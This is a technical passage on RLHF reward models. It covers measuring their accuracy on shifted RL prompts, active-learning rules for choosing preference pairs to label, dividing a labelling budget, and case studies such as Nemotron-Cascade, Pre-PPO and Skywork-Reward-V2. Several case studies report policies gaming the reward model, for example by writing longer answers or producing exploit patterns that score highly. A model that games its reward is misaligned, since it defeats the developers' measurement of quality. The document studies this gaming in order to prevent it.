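Splitting prompts by type also creates false alarms. If the reward model were 70% accurate on each of ten equally common types, the worst of the ten would score about 59% on average by chance. Developers should therefore label a fresh batch of the worst-scoring type before concluding that the reward model is less accurate on it.

Sampling rare prompt types more heavily gives a more precise estimate of the reward model's accuracy on them. Suppose 90% of the RL prompts are chat and 10% are mathematics. Labelling 200 pairs of each, instead of 360 chat pairs and 40 mathematics pairs, cuts the margin of error for mathematics from 14.2 points to 6.4. The developers then have to weight the two results by 90% and 10% to estimate overall accuracy, and the margin of error on that estimate rises from 4.5 points to 5.8.

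Low accuracy may also reflect disagreement between annotators. To tell whether disagreement or unfamiliar prompts are the cause, the same annotators can judge 400 pairs of the policy's responses to held-out labelling prompts. The difference between the reward model's accuracies on the two sets has a margin of error of about 6.4 points, so this comparison could detect a 10-point loss but not a 2-point loss like the one in the translation test. Detecting a 2-point loss 80% of the time would take about 8,200 pairs from each set. Some kinds of prompt are also harder for everyone to judge, so it helps to have a second annotator label some pairs from each set and to compare how often the annotators agree.

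Developers can also use the random sample to test any of the detectors. They can rank the 400 pairs by energy score, distance or ensemble disagreement, then compare the reward model's accuracy on the more familiar half with its accuracy on the other half. The margin of error on that difference is about 9 percentage points. If the two halves have similar accuracy, the detector is at best weak for these prompts, even if it separates French from English well.

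## Choosing which prompts to label

When a random sample shows that a reward model scores responses to some kinds of RL prompts inaccurately, the most direct remedy is to label more prompts of those kinds. Developers can afford to label only a small fraction of the prompts they might use in RL, so it matters which ones they pick.

### The labelling loop

Active learning means using the current model to decide what to label next. For a reward model, it is a loop:

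1. Collect a pool of prompts without labels.
2. Have the policy write several responses to each prompt, and form pairs from them.
3. Use a selection rule to pick the most useful pairs.
4. Ask annotators which response in each of these pairs is better.
5. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and start again.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) run a typical version in *Reviving The Classics*. In each round, they draw 500 prompts at random from a pool of 40,000. Each prompt has ten responses, which form 45 possible pairs, so there are 22,500 pairs in all. They then use the selection rule to pick 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 of these.

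A rule like this can select twenty pairs from one prompt and none from another, so it also determines which prompts are labelled. Many other loops label exactly one pair for every prompt in the pool. Their rules select only the responses, so the mix of labelled prompts is the same as in the pool.

### The information in one comparison

A label is useful to the extent that it narrows down the reward model's parameters. In the linear reward model that Zhu and colleagues study, an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability p = σ(η · z), where η is the list of reward weights and z is the difference between the two responses' features. If h is 1 when the annotator picks y₁ and 0 otherwise, the log-probability of the label is

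ℓ = h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p)

Its gradient with respect to η is (h − p) z. The Fisher information is the average of this gradient times its own transpose, and h − p has mean zero and variance p(1 − p), so

I = E[ (h − p)² ] z zᵀ = p(1 − p) z zᵀ

Information from independent comparisons adds up, so a labelled set has total information M = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) z_i z_iᵀ. With enough labels, the covariance matrix of the errors in the estimated weights is about M⁻¹.

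The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when annotators split evenly. It falls to 0.09 when 90% of them agree and to about 0.01 when 99% do. The factor z zᵀ is larger when the two responses have very different features, so the two factors often favour different pairs. If the reward depends on a single feature, two responses can tie only by having the same amount of it, in which case z is zero and the label carries no information. The most informative pair under such a reward is one that annotators would split about 92% to 8%. With several features, a tie can be very informative. For example, a close vote between a correct but messy answer and a tidy but wrong one shows how much annotators value correctness relative to layout.

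### D-optimal design and uncertainty sampling

D-optimal design picks the set of pairs that maximises log det M. A larger determinant means a smaller region in which the true weights could plausibly lie. Finding the best set exactly would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues rank the pairs by how fast the determinant rises with each pair's weight. That is the same as ranking them by

p(1 − p) · zᵀ M⁻¹ z

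where M includes all the candidate pairs. The second part is the distance measure used for detecting unfamiliar inputs, applied to the difference between two responses. One version of the rule also adds the information from earlier labels to M, so that it doesn't pay for the same information twice.

Uncertainty sampling is simpler. It picks the pairs for which the reward model's predicted p is closest to 0.5, and ignores z.

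Uncertainty sampling can waste labels. In an example from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, and two of the responses are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A sensible reward model puts p near 0.5 for this pair, but the label would be worthless. Asghari and colleagues instead train an ensemble of 100 small networks and pick the pair whose predicted p varies most across the networks. For the same prompt, this rule picked "positive" and "Neutral". The rule also avoids repeatedly selecting pairs on which people really are evenly split. Uncertainty sampling keeps selecting these pairs because p stays at 0.5 however many labels the developers buy.

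None of these rules takes the RL prompts into account. Suppose the pool contains chat, mathematics and legal drafting, the RL prompts contain only chat and mathematics, and each kind of prompt depends on one feature of its own. The determinant of M is then the product of the amounts of information about the three features. If the labels are equally noisy, this product is largest when each kind of prompt gets the same number of labels, so D-optimal design assigns a third of them to legal drafting. If the pool had 50 such kinds of prompt and RL used two of them, 96% of the labels would go to prompts that RL never uses. Uncertainty sampling could do even worse, assigning every label to legal drafting if the reward model already has firm predictions on chat and mathematics but not on legal drafts.

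### A criterion based on the RL prompts

What developers want to reduce is the error on the RL prompts. For weights that are off by Δ, that error is Δᵀ Σ_RL Δ, with Σ_RL the average of z zᵀ in RL, as before. Since Δ has a covariance of about M⁻¹, the expected error is

E[ Δᵀ Σ_RL Δ ] ≈ trace( M⁻¹ Σ_RL )

The developers should pick the labels that make this as small as possible. The expression resembles the one Ge and colleagues derive for covariate shift, except that they take the labelled data as given. One more label on a pair with feature difference z lowers the trace by

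v · zᵀ M⁻¹ Σ_RL M⁻¹ z / (1 + v · zᵀ M⁻¹ z), where v = p(1 − p)

In the three-part pool, this quantity is zero for every legal draft, because Σ_RL is zero in that direction. But the criterion can still give value to prompts that RL won't use. If legal drafts and mathematics shared a feature, such as whether each step follows from the last, labels on legal drafts would have some value.

Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimal design partly because it doesn't require specifying the cases on which the model will make predictions. In RLHF, specifying those cases takes little effort because the developers already have the RL prompts. They can estimate Σ_RL without labels by having the policy answer a sample of those prompts and computing the features.

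The main weakness of design methods is the features they use. Liu, Shi and Sun note that these methods often rely on local approximations to a nonlinear reward model, and that the quality of these approximations is not well understood. As noted earlier, labels on chat prompts may also be poor evidence about mathematics prompts, even when the model uses the same feature for both.

Reserving a small part of the labelling budget for RL prompts drawn at random limits how poor the coverage can be. If a share s of all labelled pairs uses such prompts, the density ratio is at most 1/s everywhere, whichever prompts the other pairs use, so C_prompt is at most 1/√s. A 10% share therefore keeps C_prompt below about 3.2 without any assumption about features.

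### Dividing a budget between two kinds of prompt

Suppose 90% of the RL prompts are chat and 10% are mathematics, the two have no features in common, and labels are equally noisy on both. The squared error on each kind is then inversely proportional to its number of labels. With a budget of N labels, of which a share a goes to chat, the average squared error on the RL prompts is proportional to

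0.9 / (aN) + 0.1 / ((1 − a)N)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a/(1 − a) = √0.9 / √0.1 = 3, so 75% of the labels should go to chat and 25% to mathematics. The errors below are multiples of the error on one kind of prompt when all N labels go to it.

| Chat / mathematics labels | Error on chat | Error on mathematics | Average on RL prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
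| 75% / 25% | 1.33 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 90% / 10% | 1.11 | 10.00 | 2.00 |

Copying the RL mix is no better here than the even split that D-optimal design would choose. Either would need 25% more labels to match the 75/25 split, because labels have diminishing returns. The first few hundred mathematics labels remove much more error than the same number added to a large set of chat labels.

Copying the RL mix gives the lowest possible C_prompt, 1, compared with 1.06 for the 75/25 split. But C_prompt measures only how much the training error can grow in RL. Changing which prompts are labelled also changes the training error itself, so minimising C_prompt alone is the wrong aim.

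The gain from the square-root rule depends on how uneven the RL mix is. There is no gain if every kind of prompt has an equal share. If one kind makes up 91% of the mix and nine others make up 1% each, copying the mix takes 2.9 times as many labels as the best split.

More generally, the number of labels for each kind of prompt should be proportional to s√(q/c), where s is the standard deviation of the noise in its labels, q is its share of the RL prompts and c is the cost of a label. If mathematics labels were three times as noisy as chat labels, an even split would be best. It can also be worth paying more for better annotators. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models in which an annotator's reliability multiplies the score gap. In these models, doubling the reliability gives about four times as much information on a close pair, so an expert who costs three times as much could still provide more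 information for the money.

Labels that developers already have count towards the target. Suppose they have 9,500 chat pairs and 500 mathematics pairs, and the RL prompts are split evenly between the two. Under the same assumptions, adding 500 mathematics labels would cut the average squared error almost in half, compared with about 5% for adding 500 labels in the old mix.

The best division of labels between prompt types changes when those types share features. In the earlier layout-and-correctness example, if half of the chat pairs contain a factual mistake, half of the RL prompts are mathematics, and all comparisons are equally close, the trace is smallest when 27% of the labels are for mathematics prompts. Without the factual mistakes, the best share would be 50%.

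### Three experiments with active selection

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, including random selection, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and public reward models replaced annotators. The reward model they trained was a small network on top of fixed embeddings. They tested how well it ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 test prompts, and how good its top choice was.

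The two versions of D-optimal design did best and varied least between runs. They also worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. However, the pool and the test prompts came from the same dataset, so there was no prompt shift to correct. Testing on prompts that cover the whole pool also favors rules that spread labels across it.

Letting annotators compare responses to different prompts improved every rule, and uncertainty sampling improved the most. This result probably applies more to the simulated annotators than to people, because a reward model can compare any two scores, while a person would struggle to say whether a poem is better than a proof.

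Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design spends labels on questions that the data have already settled. If the estimated score gap is 5 ± 3, the first response is almost certainly better, and a narrower range wouldn't change the ranking. If it is 0.5 ± 1, the ranking is still open. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

(uncertainty in the gap) − (size of the estimated gap)

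They give an example with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small score gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule based only on uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² labels to rank every pair correctly, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

They tested the rule against random selection and four other methods on Anthropic's preference data, using the original human labels, fixed embeddings and batches of 50 pairs. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, it was consistently the most accurate. D-optimal design started well and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. The rule also beat all five when the reward models picked the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, though some of the margins could be due to chance.

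In a synthetic test with 100 pairs, uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method, including random selection. Forty of the pairs had small score gaps and differed from one another in only a few directions. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those 40, and the resulting labels gave little information about the rest.

Here too, the pool matched the test prompts because both came from random splits of one dataset. Zhao and Jun's rule tries to rank every pair in the pool, so it would still request labels for closely matched responses to legal drafting prompts. It could be adapted to aim only at ranking the pairs from RL prompts. Even then, it would aim for correct rankings, while RL also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

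Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, work on a larger scale. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback, had a pool of 30 language models write responses, and used a selection rule to pick one pair per prompt for a language model to judge. They then trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on the resulting data, both as a policy with DPO and as a reward model. The table shows the gain over the untrained model in percentage points. They estimate that differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model could be noise.

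| Pair selected for each prompt | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Strong response and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |

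Three established selection rules produced worse policies than random selection, and two of them also produced worse reward models. Melikidze and colleagues found that DTS and MaxMinLCB often paired two strong answers, which left little difference to learn from. Their own rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, select pairs with a large gap between the answers. For DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way worked better than 60,000 random ones. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full set. However, Shen and colleagues found that D-optimal design beat a rule that picks the largest predicted gap.

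The benchmarks in this study use prompts that differ from those in the UltraFeedback pool, so there was prompt shift. But every rule labelled every prompt once, so the differences between the rows come entirely from the responses.

None of the three studies therefore tests whether choosing prompts can correct a mismatch with the RL prompts. A suitable test would use a pool with many kinds of prompt and an RL set with only a few of them. It would compare the trace criterion with D-optimal design, random selection from the whole pool, and random selection from the RL prompts alone. The more complex methods would need to outperform random selection from the RL prompts, which is easy to use because it requires no features or uncertainty estimates.

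Tests with simulated annotators may also overstate the benefit of active selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on control tasks, mostly with simulated labels. When the labels came from crowdworkers, no method did better with active selection than with random selection. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers had conflicting preferences, which the methods could not represent. Zhao and Jun's results show a gain with human labels, but their largest gains may not carry over to annotators who disagree more.

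### Collecting preferences repeatedly during training

Developers can also collect new preferences each time they update the policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual cycle: train a reward model, train the policy against it, have the new policy answer a fresh sample of prompts, label the responses, and repeat. Every round draws prompts from the same distribution ρ and only the responses change, so this version of the cycle corrects response shift but doesn't cover prompts that ρ leaves out.

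Anthropic collected comparisons in repeated rounds for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In each round, it trained a new model from scratch on the enlarged dataset, and crowdworkers then compared responses from several versions at once, which kept the data varied. The first results were hard to interpret because the new policy was trained on about 20% more data and with better settings than the old one. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes weekly rounds as typical of these early projects.

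Meta did the same for *Llama 2* (2023), collecting more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as nearly tied, which makes the later labels less useful than p(1 − p) alone would suggest. Near ties have the highest p(1 − p), but if the two responses are also nearly identical, z is small and the label contains little information.

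A prompt in the middle of a conversation contains the whole exchange so far, including the model's own replies, so a new policy leads to new prompts even if users open with the same questions. Meta also deliberately changed the labelling prompts by collecting longer conversations over time.

Asghari and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on choosing responses rather than prompts. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 varied prompts, with one comparison per prompt and a larger reward model as the annotator. One method collected every label on responses from the starting policy. The best method updated the policy and reward model after every 64 labels, and used the ensemble to pick which two of 16 responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the first method's result at 200,000. All the methods used the same prompts in the same random order,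 so the tenfold reduction in labels came from using responses from a more recent policy, choosing better pairs and changing the training algorithm. Both Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also refreshes the prompts. Meta used it to train 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the developers sampled prompts from live traffic, used embeddings to remove near-duplicates, and adjusted the mix to match chosen proportions. At least 10% of the prompts had to be the first turn of a conversation, and no character could account for more than 3%, however popular. Like the square-root rule, this cap moves labels from common prompts to rare ones.

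The developers tested each reward model on later batches of preferences, before and after adding those batches to its training data. These are the accuracies on comparisons of responses to recorded conversations:

| Batch | Before adding it | After adding it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% |

A reward model only a month or so out of date was not much more accurate than guessing. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, accuracy on new batches started even lower, between 50% and 55%, and rose to between 63% and 67%. Over the same period, newer data raised accuracy on recorded conversations from September only from 72.5% to 74.2%, so the labels seem to have been useful mainly for prompts and responses from the same time.

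Prompts can't be the only cause of these jumps, because each batch also contained responses from newer models and the questions put to annotators changed somewhat, although the guidelines stayed mostly the same. An online experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of prompts, though only of those used in the RL stage. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from either the latest version's traffic or earlier versions' traffic. The newer prompts led to 10.6% more engagement per active user. The reward model may have scored responses to these prompts more accurately, or training on them may have better prepared the model for the conversations users were having.

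Fresh prompts also don't prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. One trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9% after version 12 was released. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

Developers could separate the two effects by keeping the previous policy and labelling four small sets in each round, one for each combination of old or new prompts and old or new policy. If the current reward model does badly on new prompts even when the old policy answers them, developers need to label new prompts. If it does badly only on the new policy's answers, labelling that policy's answers to old prompts may be enough. Sets of 400 pairs are large enough to detect losses like those in the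 table.

Several annotators should label each test pair. In another experiment by Nie and colleagues, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where three annotators agreed, but accuracy stayed between 59% and 60% on pairs with one randomly chosen label. With only single labels, the developers could easily have concluded that the new data were useless.

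## Choosing prompts and reward sources for the RL stage

Developers can also keep the preference data the same and change which prompts the reward model scores. In the earlier example, mathematics makes up 5% of the labelling prompts and half of the RL prompts, so C_prompt is 2.29. If a verifier scores the mathematics, the reward model scores only chat. The density ratio is then 1/0.95 for chat and 0 for mathematics, and C_prompt falls to 1.03. The reward model's mean absolute error in RL falls from 0.20 to 0.10 without any new labels. Dropping the mathematics prompts from RL would reduce C_prompt and the error by the same amount, but the policy would not be trained on mathematics.

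### The Nemotron-Cascade recipe

*Nemotron-Cascade* trains policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters using RL on one domain at a time. RLHF comes first, followed by instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. A rule-based checker scores the mathematical answers, and test cases score the competition programs.

The reward model for the RLHF stage has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 came from two human-annotated datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The NVIDIA team generated the rest. For some of these pairs, a language model rewrote the prompt to be slightly off-topic, and a strong model's answer to the rewritten prompt was used as the rejected response to the original.

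The RLHF prompts were a subset of the prompts in these pairs. The team excluded mathematics and competitive programming because it expected verifiers to score them more reliably. The reward model still had some coverage of these subjects, since HelpSteer3 includes science and coding questions, and the model was 98.4% accurate on the reasoning part of RewardBench.

The evidence for the team's main claims varies in strength:

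| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Prompts outside the reward model's training distribution often cause instability or collapse | An observation from development, with no reported comparison |
| Including mathematics prompts in RLHF lowers the AIME25 score by 2% | One figure from early experiments |
| Larger reward models produce better policies | Controlled runs with reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters |

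AIME25, a 2025 mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so a 2% drop is about 0.6 of a problem. Ordinary variation between training runs could plausibly cause a drop of that size.

The comparison of reward models is more convincing. The team built the reward models from four sizes of the same language model and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Training with it also gave an AIME25 score about 3% higher than training with the smallest, while coding scores differed by less than 1%. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers.

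These runs varied the reward model but not the prompts, so they don't show that a large reward model handles unfamiliar prompts better. Testing that would require training with both familiar and unfamiliar prompts at each reward model size. Ivison and colleagues varied both the reward model and the prompts, with mixed results. Unfamiliar prompts also can't be the only cause of instability, because the team extended stable training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model from 350 steps to 950 by changing how it averaged the loss and by limiting extreme rewards.

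Leaving out mathematics and competitive programming did not stop the policy from improving at them. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy that can answer with or without written reasoning:

| Benchmark | Before RL | After RLHF | After instruction-following RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| AIME25 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
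| IFEval (precise instructions) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 |

The team attributes the gains in mathematics and programming to less repetitive answers, which use fewer tokens and so leave more room to finish the reasoning.

The 20.7-point fall on IFEval suggests that matching prompts by topic may not be enough. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The team says that the RLHF prompts were similar in meaning to IFEval's, but that the reward model favoured qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. A reward model can therefore give the wrong reward on a familiar kind of prompt if its annotators did not judge responses on what the developers now care about.

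### Letting a verifier overrule the reward model

A verifier restored the IFEval score, but verifiers also miss some flaws. If a prompt asks for a summary within 300 words, a badly written summary gets full marks as long as it is short enough. In early experiments, training on the verifier alone lowered the policy's ArenaHard score.

For the policies that always reason before answering, *Nemotron-Cascade* combines the two sources:

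reward = 1 + σ(r̂) if the response satisfies the instructions, and 0 otherwise

Here r̂ is the reward model's score after subtracting the average for that prompt's responses and dividing by their standard deviation. A response that passes the check gets a reward between 1 and 2, so reward model errors cannot rank a failing response above a passing one. With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning policy's score rose from 45.5 to 83.3 on IFEval and fell from 89.9 to 86.3 on ArenaHard.

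*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reverses the order. It first trains the policy to follow instructions using only the verifier's reward, then uses RLHF to recover the general quality lost in that stage. The new reward model is a 235-billion-parameter language model that writes out its reasoning before scoring two responses. The RLHF prompts still come from the reward model's own data sources, but this time RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction-following scores.

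*Nemotron-Cascade* had predicted that a stronger reward model of this type would help, but the second recipe also added a KL penalty of 0.03 and ran RLHF for about 30 steps instead of 800. Either change would have limited the damage, so the reward model may not fully explain the improvement.

### Selecting prompts by their reward scores

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses reward scores to decide which prompts a reward model can score, rather than topic labels, which are a crude guide. The ByteDance team had one million RL prompts and collected another five million, mostly from public sources. A 25-billion-parameter policy trained on all six million had an average test score of 37.7, the same as when it was trained on the original million.

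Their reward system uses verifiers to check some answers directly, for example by running code, and a generative reward model to compare other answers with a reference. A score of 0.5 from the generative model means the answer and the reference are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known correct solution. For other tasks, a Bradley-Terry reward model chooses the best of several answers from the starting policy as the reference.

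About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which would mean the policy nearly always beat strong references. The team read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that exploited the reward model. These problems were more common and more severe at higher scores.

The selection method, Pre-PPO, follows from that finding:

1. Score the policy's answers to the new prompts with the generative reward model.
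2. Normalise the scores within each domain, because typical scores differ between domains.
3. Keep the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores.
4. Add them to the original million and train the policy again.

The team also changed the order of training, starting the policy on coding prompts, then gradually introducing mathematics, and finally using the full mix. With both changes, the 25-billion-parameter policy's average rose from 37.7 to 38.8. On a harder test set, the score of a policy with about 150 billion parameters rose from 34.0 to 35.4, and Pre-PPO alone accounted for 1.1 points of that 1.4-point gain. The larger policy's scores from human evaluators also rose, from 64.4 to 67.6.

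Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. This suggests that the scores are useful, although the number of prompts also changed. A comparison with a random 10% from each domain would separate the effect of low scores from the effect of adding fewer prompts.

### Hard prompts and unreliable rewards

Shen and colleagues describe the low-scoring prompts as harder to learn from and less open to exploitation. But a prompt may also score low because the reward model underrates a good answer, or because a wrong reference solution penalises correct answers. If true quality and scoring error were independent and normally distributed across prompts, with equal variance, the lowest tenth of scores would average about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, and scoring error would account for half of that shortfall.

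A reward error does no harm if it is the same for every answer to a prompt, but a wrong reference solution is harmful because it reverses the ranking of right and wrong answers. If every answer to a very hard prompt gets the same low score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

In a later test, the team put the rejected mathematics and logic prompts back into training, and the overall results improved slightly. High scores on those prompts, where the reward model had a correct solution for comparison, may therefore have meant mainly that the prompts were easy. In creative writing, where it had no such solution, high scores seem to have come more often from exploitation of the reward model.

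Results over the course of training fit this explanation. Performance on tasks with verifiers improved throughout. On tasks scored by a reward model, it improved until about step 2,800 if the reward model had a correct solution and until about step 2,100 if it did not. The three groups contain different tasks, however, so the reward source may not be the only reason for the difference.

Developers can distinguish hard prompts from unreliable rewards by having a verifier or human judges check the policy's answers to a sample of low-scoring prompts. If most of the answers are wrong, the prompts are hard, but if most are right, the problem is in the reward model or the reference.

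The rule also needs scores that are relative to a reference. Otherwise, the arbitrary offsets in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's scores could make the lowest 10% come mostly from one dataset.

### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward source separately, whereas studies that compare verifiers with reward models usually change both at once. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts per run, drawn from competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, chat requests from UltraFeedback, or a mixture. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the RL objective had no KL penalty.

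| Prompts | Reward source | MATH500 | AIME, 2024–2026 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
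| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Verifier for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 |

On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model lowered the MATH500 score by 1.0 point and the AIME score by 1.8. Training only on chat gave scores 0.6 points lower on MATH500 and 2.6 lower on AIME than training on verifier-scored mathematics. In the mixed runs, using a verifier for the mathematics half raised MATH500 by 2.4 points and AIME by 1.2, but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.5. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 in this run to bring them closer to the verifier's scale, which may have weakened learning from chat and may explain part of the AlpacaEval 2 drop.

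These results support using a verifier for mathematics where one exists, but the benefit is small and appears mostly on the hardest problems. They give little reason to exclude a subject just because it has no verifier. On the questions from many subjects, switching to the reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.7 points and left mathematics scores almost unchanged, though coding scores fell.

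That conclusion may not hold for a narrow reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2's training data was so varied that it probably covered mathematics, so these runs hardly test what happens on prompts the reward model doesn't cover. The mathematics scores are also a weak test of reward accuracy, since even training on chat prompts raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points.

### What restriction leaves out

Some prompts have neither a reliable reward model nor a verifier. *Nemotron-Cascade* excluded mathematics from RLHF and then removed proofs from its mathematics stage because rule-based software can't check them. The policy got no practice at proofs in either stage, even though users may well ask for them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses RLHF partly to improve answers to mathematics and coding problems that have no verifier, which gives the policy some practice but with a less reliable reward.

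Training on some kinds of prompts can partly make up for leaving out others, but the transfer is uneven. Yin and colleagues found that chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, while mathematics training improved chat much less. General-Reasoner-4B, which trained on 46 times as many verifiable prompts, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Increasing the number of chat prompts from 1,000 to 3,000 and then 5,000 raised the score from 34.8 to 46.4 and 61.2, though the larger sets also involved more training steps. Excluding open-ended requests because the reward model might misjudge them could therefore do more harm than the misjudgments would.

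Training on a narrow set of prompts can also damage a model's other abilities. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), another NVIDIA recipe, trains on all its verifier-scored tasks together because training on one at a time often caused unrecoverable losses elsewhere. *Nemotron-Cascade*, however, trains on one domain after another and reports that later stages rarely harmed earlier gains. Performance fluctuated enough in its successor that the recipe added a stage in which the policy learns from its own best earlier versions.

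Developers who exclude some prompts from RL should therefore still test on them. They can also do two short training runs, one with the doubtful prompts and one without, and have people or a verifier judge both policies' answers to prompts of that kind. If including the prompts helps despite the errors in the reward, there is no reason to leave them out.

### Training reward models on broader data

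A broader reward model makes it less necessary to restrict the prompts. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained eight reward models on 26 million of them. People checked a small part of the data, and language models labelled much of the rest, guided by similar human-checked examples.

Each time the current reward model misjudged a human-checked pair, the pipeline retrieved up to eight similar pairs for labelling, to collect more data where the model was weak. If the model was right with confidence p, the pipeline retrieved 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a confident correct judgement added only one.

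A high C_prompt is much less worrying for a very large dataset than for a small one, because even a rare topic may have plenty of labels. Suppose a topic makes up 0.1% of the 26 million pairs and half of the RL prompts. C_prompt is then 15.8, which is high, but there are still 26,000 pairs on that topic, and the effective sample size is about 104,000.

The new models did much better on difficult benchmarks. The earlier Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7% on RM-Bench and 71.8% on RewardBench 2, while its successor on the same base model scored 92.8% and 84.1%. The original RewardBench would have shown little of this progress, because the earlier model already scored 93.1% there and the new 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored only 93.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to careful data selection and labelling as well as to the amount of data.

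More data doesn't always help, though. The *Nemotron-Cascade* team started from a 72-billion-parameter model already trained on about 15 million varied preferences, then trained it on their own 82,000 pairs. It scored 94.1% on RewardBench, compared with 95.2% for a model without the extra preferences. RewardBench is a poor test of unfamiliar prompts, so the extra data may have had benefits the benchmark didn't measure.

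A more accurate reward model may not train a better policy either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judges that reasoned in writing were more accurate at every size than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons on creative writing. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. All the prompts came from the same broad source, so a more accurate judge can train a worse policy without any obvious prompt shift. Increasing the judge's size generally improved the policy, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

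*Nemotron 3 Nano* cites earlier evidence that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. Even so, its developers ran RLHF on the same prompts they had used to train their 235-billion-parameter reward model.

### Rewards from written criteria

Another way to cover new prompts is to give the reward model written criteria instead of expecting it to infer them from old preferences. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

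r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

Here c_k is a criterion for prompt x, s is how well the response meets it, and w_k is the criterion's weight. For a proof, one criterion might be that every step follows from the previous ones.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, build such a reward without any preference data. Before training begins, GPT-5 writes weighted criteria for each RL prompt, and a smaller model writes code to check explicit constraints such as length. During RL, a general language model judges each criterion and also gives the response an overall score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

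(criteria score + code score + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

If the prompt has no constraints that code can check, the formula omits the code score and divides by 1 + α.

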